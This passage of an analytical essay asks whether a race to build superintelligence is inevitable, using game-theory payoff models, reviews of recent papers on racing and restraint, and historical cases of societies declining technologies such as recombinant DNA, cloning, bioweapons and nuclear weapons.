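Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. A respectable theory supports this excuse. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that most scientific discoveries are "multiples", which two or more people make independently. He thought many apparent exceptions were cases where others were close behind and dropped the work when they saw the answer in print. Feynman won his Nobel Prize for calculations that Julian Schwinger and Sin-Itiro Tomonaga had each worked out separately. Several physicists besides Rotblat thought of an atomic bomb soon after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938.

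Researchers in a field sometimes make the same discovery independently because they know the same facts and face the same unsolved problems. Once the facts are known, anyone with the training can take the next step.

When several groups are looking for the same idea, one group's decision to abstain may delay its discovery only slightly. Suppose five groups each have a 30 percent chance of finding it in any given year. On average, the first success comes after about 1.2 years. If one group gives up on principle, the average rises to about 1.3 years, a delay of some six weeks. If there were only two groups to begin with, one group's withdrawal would raise the average from about 2 years to 3.3.

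Each of the five can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change very little, but if all five withdrew, nobody would find the idea. Multiple discovery is therefore a good argument against relying on individual conscience, but not against a collective agreement. The historical record is also biased, since a list of discoveries can't include the ones nobody pursued.

The physicist Edward Teller, a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, went further in an interview with the Academy of Achievement. He thought scientists were conceited to believe that they create anything new, when they only find what is already there. This fairly describes nuclear fission, since uranium splits the same way no matter who is looking, but not a bomb or a trained AI model, which exist only if somebody pays to build them.

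### Ideas cost less than machines

In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the newspapers, went for a walk, irritated, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. According to The New Yorker, the AI researcher Stuart Russell tells this story to colleagues as a warning that breakthroughs can happen overnight. It is a good warning about ideas, which a person can have without funding or equipment.

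The next stage was still fairly cheap. Chadwick complained in a letter, quoted by Brown, that his laboratory in Liverpool had been running on less money than some men spend on tobacco. Rotblat had two research assistants when he began his bomb research there. The Liverpool experiments helped establish that a bomb was feasible, but they also showed that making one would take an enormous industrial effort, which is why the British joined the Americans.

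In 1942, German physicists knew about the same possibilities as the Americans, and there is no reason to think they were less curious. But the Germans judged a bomb too large an effort to undertake during the war. Their project remained a modest programme of reactor research, while the United States funded the effort to build a bomb and succeeded.

Developing frontier AI is more like building the atomic bomb than like Szilard's walk, because a researcher can think of a better training method alone, but testing it at full scale takes more compute than an individual researcher can afford. By 2015, the companies that could afford it had commercial reasons to buy it. Google reportedly paid half a billion dollars for the AI company DeepMind, and Bostrom remarked that even a 1 percent improvement to an algorithm that recommends books on Amazon was worth a lot. Researchers at these companies may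 well have been motivated by curiosity, but their employers decided which projects received computing power.

Curiosity is also fairly easy to redirect. After the war, Rotblat moved into medical physics and became absorbed in how radiation affects living tissue, supervising a study that used 30,000 mice. A funder who stopped paying for larger AI models could pay the same people to study how existing ones work, and many would probably find that just as interesting.

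Curious people can also agree to hold back. Rotblat proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons, and according to Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), his Liverpool colleagues seem to have received the idea warmly. Biologists did pause some genetic-engineering experiments in the 1970s, around the time of their Asilomar conference, and employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in their 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The people who know a problem best are often the first to see its dangers, and their shared interest in it gives them a way to reach each other.

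Suppose a trusted treaty ended the rivalry and nobody would pay for frontier training. Researchers would still have universities, ordinary computers and everything already in print. They would probably go on finding better methods, more slowly than now, but they couldn't train a frontier model on a university budget, so curiosity would not keep the present race going. Over time, though, better methods and cheaper chips would both reduce the cost of building a system of a given ability. The treaty would eventually have to bind anyone with a good idea and a moderate budget, and some of those people would want to see whether their idea worked.

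## Do the incentives really reward the fastest builder?

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is best for each of them whatever the others do. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she compares them to chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. She also imagines rival cities dragging wooden horses through their gates for fear that an enemy will get one first, though nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

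Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on everyone else and giving up on an agreement with rivals they assume will never stop. Both justifications require that builders actually benefit from speed, not just that many people are hurrying.

In a 2023 article for Time, she gave one reason why racing to build AI might not benefit the builder. A country can win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of this one may be the AI itself. She pictured a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would.

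### When racing pays

In another example with made-up numbers, countries A and B can each race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, or hold back. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize. If both hold back, each gets 50. But if either races, a disaster happens with probability q, and both countries get −100 instead.

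| | Value to A | At q = 10% | At q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races alone | 100 − 200q | 80 | 20 |
| Both race | 50 − 150q | 35 | −10 |
| B races alone | −100q | −10 | −40 |

If B races, A should race too whenever q is below 1, because holding back would leave A with the same chance of disaster and no chance of the prize.

If B holds back, A gets 50 by also holding back and 100 − 200q by racing, so racing is better for A only if q is below 25 percent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below that threshold and a stag hunt when q is above it. The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, but a hunter who waits for the stag while his partner chases rabbits catches nothing.

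A's best choice in a stag hunt depends on what it expects B to do. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks the probability that B will hold back is above (1 − q)/3q. At q = 30 percent, A has to be 78 percent sure that B will hold back. The threshold falls to 50 percent at q = 40 percent and 22 percent at q = 60 percent. So two countries that both see a 30 percent chance of disaster would still race if each were only 70 percent sure that the other would hold back.

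*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for where the line falls. Gains and losses are measured from the outcome in which both hold back. If disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, the line is at 1/(k + 1). In the example above, winning gains 50 and disaster loses 150, so k is 3 and the line is at 25 percent. It drops to 10 percent if k is 9 and to 1 percent if k is 99.

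The post replies to Hunter Ash, who wrote on social media that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By this rule, that is true only for someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good. According to the post, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, have both put the chance of doom at 10 percent or more. At 10 percent, they should prefer joint restraint to racing alone if they think doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

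The line doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, and the post presents this as an answer to people who dread a rival's victory. The answer is only partial, because that dread affects how much A needs to trust B. If losing to B were as bad as a disaster (−100 instead of 0), the line would still be at 25 percent, but at q = 40 percent A would have to be 67 percent sure of B, up from 50 percent.

The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, although two racers may push each other into taking more risks. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent with one racer and 60 percent with two. If B races, A's expected payoff is −30 if it holds back and −40 if it races too. Holding back is then A's best choice whatever B does.

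### The case for racing

People who want their country to race usually think the prize is enormous. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means a lead large enough to dominate the whole world.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known argument for racing in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argued that a country a few months behind could stay behind permanently. He thought any treaty would be unstable because a country could break out of it too easily and each would fear that the other was about to. Ash adds that nuclear deterrence is not a reassuring precedent. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing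 them, and its rival can fire back, but if superintelligence acts as soon as someone switches it on, a country that kept to the treaty would have nothing to retaliate with.

The other half of the case is about who would win. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing the most powerful AI before authoritarian states do. An authoritarian government with a decisive advantage might never lose power, at home or abroad. Someone who believes this will put the payoff for losing far below 0 and want a lot of assurance before agreeing to hold back.

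Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the position before they attack it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every cognitive task. They find four assumptions behind the call to race:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
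- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Somebody else is racing, or probably will.

They also credit the advocates with a good point about safety. Researchers may need advanced systems, both to study and to use as assistants, to learn how to make such systems safe. If so, slowing AI development would also slow safety research, and the delay would improve safety less than people hope.

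### Dangers that come with the prize

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the advocates' main assumption, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and use it to argue against them. They also assume that states are rational, care most about their own survival, and understand what superintelligence could do.

A state in that world would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system might disable its nuclear deterrent. It would have reason to attack the project early, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres. If poor security let it steal the results instead, it might not need to attack, but the leader would lose its lead and the race would be pointless. Good security makes war more likely because it makes theft harder.

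If the project survives this, its builders have to control a system that can defeat the armies of the great powers. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a system would have to arrive suddenly, since slow progress would let rivals keep up, and that sudden progress leaves very little time to work out how to control it. If the builders do control it, the few people in charge could also use it to overpower their own country. That could end democracy in the United States, even though the race was meant to protect democracy from China.

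Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These payoffs assume that their table lists the column player first, since only that order fits their text.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 percent sure that its rival will too, which is why they think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. But the threshold is this low because the example values joint restraint at 10. If joint restraint were worth 3, the state would have to be more than 50 percent sure.

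The weak point is their claim that a "non-negligible" chance of war, lost control or political upheaval would be enough to make both states prefer restraint. A 10 percent chance of disaster is not negligible, but in the worked example a state still gets 80 from racing alone and 50 from joint restraint. They also describe a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence because it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it does and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. Their point about democracy may not deter anyone either, since the people who decide whether to race may expect to end up with the power themselves.

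Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think disaster is nearly certain, so they don't weigh the risks. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend, so it doesn't matter whether good or bad people build it. In the worked example, with q at 95 percent, racing beats holding back by only 2.5 points when the rival races. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the case for racing mostly disappears, but its advocates don't accept a q anywhere near 95 percent.

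### Whether restraint can influence a rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion but rely less on one kind of disaster. They list five, including a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse, and a preventive war. Solving the technical problem of alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their designers or users intend, would remove only the takeover risk. They also argue that racing wastes safety research, because a test that reveals a dangerous system is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

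They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a player gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff when both race to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. With these changes, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

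That is true only in the strict sense. If the rival holds back, racing and restraint are both worth 3. If the rival races, racing is worth 1 and restraint is worth 0. A country with these payoffs never does worse by racing, and it should race if it has any doubt at all about its rival. Oddly, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't lower the payoff for racing alone on account of the dangers, although a lone racer can lose control of its system too. If they had, the game would have become a stag hunt. (They do warn that only the order of their numbers matters.)

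Their argument therefore depends on one country's choice being able to change the other's, which the table leaves out. Suppose B has an 80 percent chance of holding back if A does, but only a 20 percent chance if A races. With the revised numbers, holding back is then worth 2.4 to A and racing is worth 1.4.

This argument is sensible if B can see what A is doing and has time to respond. It fails if B is determined to build the system anyway, or suspects that A's restraint is a trick. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. As of 2025, they saw no real race to AGI. Governments were spending little on frontier systems, researchers moved between companies and countries, and many developers let anyone download their models. That was fair evidence that nobody was yet committed to racing, but it doesn't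 show how China would have responded if the United States had decided to hold back.

### A pause in each state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the question in more detail. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The harm from a disaster is C, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. A final variable, σ, is uncertainty about the technology. When it is high, being ahead or speeding up has less effect on who wins.

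For two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give two thresholds for C. If C is below about 1.6, both states race. If it is above about 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less.

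States with unequal capabilities behave differently. With a capability gap of 0.2 and σ again at 0.1, the leader would pause even against a racing rival once C passed about 1.4, but the state behind would keep racing until C reached about 3.6. Between those values, the state behind could take advantage of the leader's pause.

But Roussel and colleagues may make pausing look better than it is. In their model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence and win the prize, with no chance of disaster. If both states pause, they get all the benefits safely, as if any pause were long enough to solve the safety problem. If a joint pause meant that neither state got anything from the technology, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7.

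They also argue that governments are growing more afraid, which would bring a moratorium closer. Much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded soon after taking office. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

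All these models focus on the final prize, but developers also earn money along the way. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, includes these earnings in its model. In each round, AGI may arrive, and until it does, both countries collect returns from their ordinary AI products.

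Suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. Accelerating then gains 25. If the added danger brings an expected harm of 40, the country ends up 15 worse off and should stay careful as long as its rival does. But suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, so that nine rounds of ordinary business come first on average. If faster releases earn the country an extra 2 in each of those rounds, it gains 18, which outweighs the 15 and makes accelerating the better choice.

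This is good support for Vinge's premise that each advance benefits its builder, at least for the next model and the one after that. But a developer could take a series of steps that each seem worth the risk, even though the combined risk is too high. If five steps each carry an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the combined chance is 41 percent. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds cumulative risks to a model of the race and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

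The people making these decisions also have personal incentives. As Grace pointed out in Time, it may not matter much to most of us whether Meta beats Microsoft, but it can matter a great deal to researchers and investors who want fame or fortune. A reader of the forum post added that a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing could gain decades of life, or more, from getting it early. Such a leader might accept a risk that would make no sense for the country.

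### How much a lead is worth

The case for racing weakens if rivals can quickly catch up. Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that rivals usually can. Their clearest example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods. But the release proved that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully. Unlike o1, R1 was free to download.

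Among American companies, leads may be even shorter. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, observe that the leading developers change places on the public rankings every month or so. Ideas spread when researchers publish or change jobs. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Rivals can also steal a model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, on which only level 5 would keep out the best-resourced states.

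None of this measures the total gap between two developers. R1 caught up on one technique, after OpenAI had publicly shown that it worked. A company may also use a better model privately for months before releasing it, so rankings of released models can understate its lead. Leads that depend on factories also last longer. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chip-making machines have stayed ahead for decades, so a lead in compute may be harder to erase than a lead in ideas.

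Even a lasting lead might not be decisive. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that no country won the races for electricity, cars and computers for good. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country now has all three. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. Alexander expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber, where a country that is behind has a slightly worse one. Mateusz notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still couldn't get the result it wanted.

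In the worked example, suppose catching up is so easy that the winner gets 70 and the loser 30. Racing against a country that holds back would then be the better choice only if q were below about 12 percent, down from 25. At q = 30 percent, A would need to be only 31 percent sure that B would hold back for holding back to be A's better choice, down from 78. A government can aim for part of this effect without an agreement, by making second place less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead.

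The main exception is an intelligence explosion, in which a lead of a few months could become enormous. Alexander says that everyone he knows who believes in a sudden takeoff also expects it to end badly, because nobody would have time to correct the system between one version and the next. A sudden takeoff would therefore increase both the prize and the danger, but this doesn't tell us which would increase more. If the prize in the worked example doubled to 200, with everything else unchanged, racing alone would be worthwhile unless the takeoff pushed q, the chance of disaster, above 50 percent.

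### Talking a race into existence

In a stag hunt, a country can start racing just because it loses confidence in its rival, even if its interests and its estimate of the danger stay the same. At q = 40 percent in the worked example, A holds back if it is 60 percent sure that B will hold back, and races if it is only 40 percent sure. A few alarming speeches could lower A's confidence that much, and once A races, B should too.

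In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of a race as a danger in itself, separate from the dangers of an actual race. Such talk has since become official policy in the United States. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said of military AI that "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson think such statements may create the rivalry they describe by setting off the kind of security dilemma that Rendall and colleagues warned of.

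Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, observed that AI companies and their investors had gradually moved from talking about benefits for all humanity to describing a zero-sum contest. She thought this helped win government support but gave China a reason to join a risky race. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking a decisive advantage through AGI.

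China's leaders may discount some of this as domestic politics. American lobbyists often invoke the race when they want to avoid regulation at home, as they did when they supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Beijing could ignore the speeches, but a large American project to build superintelligence would be much harder to ignore.

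## Have societies ever declined to build something they could build?

Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can is an instance of a common belief about technology, that people eventually build whatever they can. Societies have never had to decide about superhuman machines before, but they have had to decide about bombs, microbes and cloned babies. If the belief is right, it should hold for those too.

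*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of this argument, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Bostrom's reason is that a neglected technology gets easier to develop as work on other things improves instruments and general understanding. Eventually a tiny effort is enough, or somebody reaches the same capability by another route.

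Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of work would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as research in other areas continues, for example under a permanent worldwide ban. He adds that people who obtain a capability may still choose not to use it. The conjecture also gives no dates, so we can't use it to predict whether a given machine will be built in ten years or a thousand.

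### Competition as the driving force

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has an explanation for why refusals tend not to last. He wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism, which he says most scholars treat as a straw man. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that researchers who study inventions up close find people arguing, choosing and running into dead ends, and conclude that the outcome was open. Those who compare whole centuries find regularities that nobody seems to have chosen, and are more inclined to determinism. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. He compares the determinists to someone who notices that the tides follow the Moon before anyone has a theory of gravity.

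He thinks the missing mechanism is military and economic competition. Any group can ignore a new technology, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. This can happen without a war, because people see the threat coming and adapt.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years from the early 1600s. The government gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Dafoe exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology, since it went on making some guns throughout. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. Within about fifteen years a revolution had replaced the shoguns with a government determined to modernise. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as the West left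 the country alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that an island could safely fall behind for much longer than a country on the Asian steppes.

Dafoe's mechanism works best when one group refuses and others go ahead. If all the strong groups refuse, none has an advantage that would force the others to follow. Competition also favours only technologies that leave their users stronger. A superintelligence that destroyed its builders would not be a competitive advantage, although a country might discover this only after building it. Dafoe allowed for something similar when he put environmental selection above military and economic selection, because a society can outcompete its neighbours and still ruin the conditions it needs to survive.

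### "Eventually" and "soon"

Even if Japan's refusal was bound to fail, it lasted two centuries. In *On Inevitability*, Borretti (2026) complains that the word "inevitable" sets no time limit, and that almost anything will happen eventually. People then go from claiming that machines will surpass us within a million years to claiming that we may as well build them now. He compares this to reasoning that since he will die someday, it might as well be today. He would prefer that people say "10-inevitable" when they mean that something is bound to happen within ten years, so that others can check the claim.

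Suppose a ban has a 2 percent chance of collapsing in any given year. It has about a 98 percent chance of collapsing within 200 years, so it is fair to say that it will fail eventually. But it has only an 18 percent chance of collapsing within ten years, so it should be quite useful to someone who needs ten years to learn how to make a technology safe. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, the ban would have a 65 percent chance of collapsing within those ten years and would be much less useful.

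The yearly chance will probably change. Dafoe points out that any doctoral student can experiment once computing is cheap, so a ban on AI research would become harder to maintain over time.

### Six cases and five questions

A refusal to build a technology is good evidence against inevitability only if people could have built it and had something to gain from it. The strength of the evidence also depends on whether others could detect cheating, whether anyone cheated, and how long the restraint lasted.

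| | Feasible? | Valuable to those who held back? | Could others see cheating? | Did anyone defect? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not during the moratorium | About seven months, then strict rules until the early 1980s |
| Cloning a person | Probably | Very little | Not before a birth | No confirmed case | Since 1997 |
| Editing embryos for pregnancy | Yes | Little | Not before a birth | He Jiankui, 2018 | About three years before the first breach |
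| Biological weapons | Yes | Doubtful | Hardly | The Soviet Union, for decades | Since 1969 in the United States |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, for dozens of countries | Yes | Partly | Several countries | Since about 1970, for most countries |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Not yet | Some | Unclear | Nobody known | Since 2024 |

### The pause in genetic engineering

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Some biologists worried that joining DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA research, might turn a harmless microbe into a dangerous one. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant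 DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they all observed it.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February and decided, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules in July 1976. The most hazardous experiments required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Others required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

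The scientists who stopped were giving up potentially valuable work. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. But they could expect to start again soon, and they could see that their competitors had stopped too. Once the rules were in place, the NIH had a simple way to enforce them because it paid for most of the research.

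The NIH used its power over funding after Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation in 1980, one in Israel and one in Italy. This hurt his existing grants and, for three years, his chances of getting new ones. LeRoy Walters, who served on the NIH's oversight committee, describes the case in his foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director. Walters thinks the Asilomar conference and the committee set the research back by two or three years at most. The NIH loosened the rules quickly in the early 1980s, once experience had shown that the dangers were small.

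Asilomar is a good precedent for slowing a technology down but a poor one for banning it permanently, since most of the people there wanted to continue the research. The NIH's power also depended on public money, which became a smaller share of health research spending. Walters reports that between 1986 and 1995 American industry's spending on health research tripled, from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion, while federal spending doubled. Frontier AI developers don't depend on government grants, so no funding agency could punish them as the NIH punished Cline.

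### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult sheep's cell. Dozens of countries have since banned cloning people, and there has been no confirmed case, although a company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 and never provided evidence. The technique could probably work in humans. Chinese researchers used it to clone monkeys in 2017, but they needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy animals.

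Few people would want to put women through that, and human cloning offers little in return. Cloning citizens would give a country no military advantage, and a cloning clinic would have few customers. Nearly thirty years without a cloned child is therefore weak evidence that people can resist a technology they badly want.

It took only one scientist to break the consensus against germline editing, which changes a person's genes in a way that descendants can inherit. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safer ways to keep the father's infection from reaching the children, so there was little medical reason for the edit. Chinese scientists were among those who condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

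He Jiankui's experiment comes close to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious member of a group decides for everybody. He needed only a small team, some willing couples and equipment found in many fertility clinics, and most of the world learned about the experiment after the births. Yet other laboratories did not race to catch up, perhaps because there was nothing to gain, and no other scientist is known to have repeated the experiment. That may change, because at least two American start-ups were raising money for research on embryo editing by 2025.

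### Weapons that some countries gave up

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect in 1975 with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

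As Vinge predicted about bans, one side stopped and the other went ahead. But the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war, and it is hard to find any advantage it gained from having them. The United States could give them up because it had nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little to those. A government that believed a rival's secret AI project could overpower its nuclear forces would worry more about the lack of inspections.

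The history of nuclear weapons is more encouraging because these weapons are clearly valuable to the states that have them. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. By 1975 there were seven at most, and today there are nine. Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and said this might happen "unless we are successful", so his figures were a warning as much as a forecast. Still, he made the prediction before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight can't have influenced the choice of this example.

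In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. Borretti mentions Sweden, Switzerland and Indonesia as countries that once wanted the bomb. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Some of these countries had a powerful ally to protect them, and others found the bomb too expensive or came under pressure to stop. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors check the nuclear facilities that members declare. Iraq still hid a weapons programme from them in the 1980s, and North Korea left the treaty and later tested a bomb, in 2006.

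Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have none, which counts against the idea that competition forces everyone who can build a technology to build it. But their restraint only limited the number of nuclear powers. It did not keep the weapons from being built, and these countries held back in a world where their rivals or protectors already had the bomb. If the danger from AI comes from the first superintelligence and not from the tenth, similar restraint by most countries would not prevent it.

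### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong new evidence shows them to be safe. Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Some of the scientists had been working towards mirror cells.

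The scientists who opposed creating mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, thought it was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to turn down a working technology. Researchers would also give up less than it might seem, because most of the medical promise lies in individual mirror molecules, which the scientists did not want to ban. The case suggests that it is much easier to ask people to stop before companies, careers and customers depend on the work.

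### A wider sample

Anyone can pick six cases to suit an argument. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for more of them. A case counts if somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology and held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The group's researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three:

- Geoengineering: particles in the upper atmosphere could reflect sunlight and reduce global warming. This might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has blocked most experiments.
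- Nuclear power: Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- Human challenge trials: researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought forward the covid vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines already had approval.

In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from them that are mostly about social norms. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would risk its survival, not just a fine. He also thinks regulators are cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something good. Early on, a small scientific community can do a lot to discourage or encourage work on a technology. Scientists mostly avoided research on geoengineering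 for decades until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold.

Restraint can also reinforce itself. Until about 1970, nuclear plants got cheaper by a fairly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. When regulation and protests reduced the number of new plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and the high costs then became another reason not to build.

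The weakness of these examples, which AI Impacts acknowledges, is that it's often unclear who had an incentive to go ahead. Cleaner air from nuclear power would have benefited millions of people, but no company could have charged them for it. Pfizer could not have kept much of the value of ending a pandemic a month early. If the people making the decision had little to gain, declining took little restraint.

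The project finds its cases by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and then picks promising ones, so it can show that restraint happens but not how often. The untested candidates in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* include airships, recreational drugs and nuclear explosions for construction. Nobody has a matching list of technologies that somebody wanted to stop and couldn't. The project's definition also leaves out people who refrain because they fear for themselves, the fear that would matter most if leaders came to think that superintelligence might kill them too.

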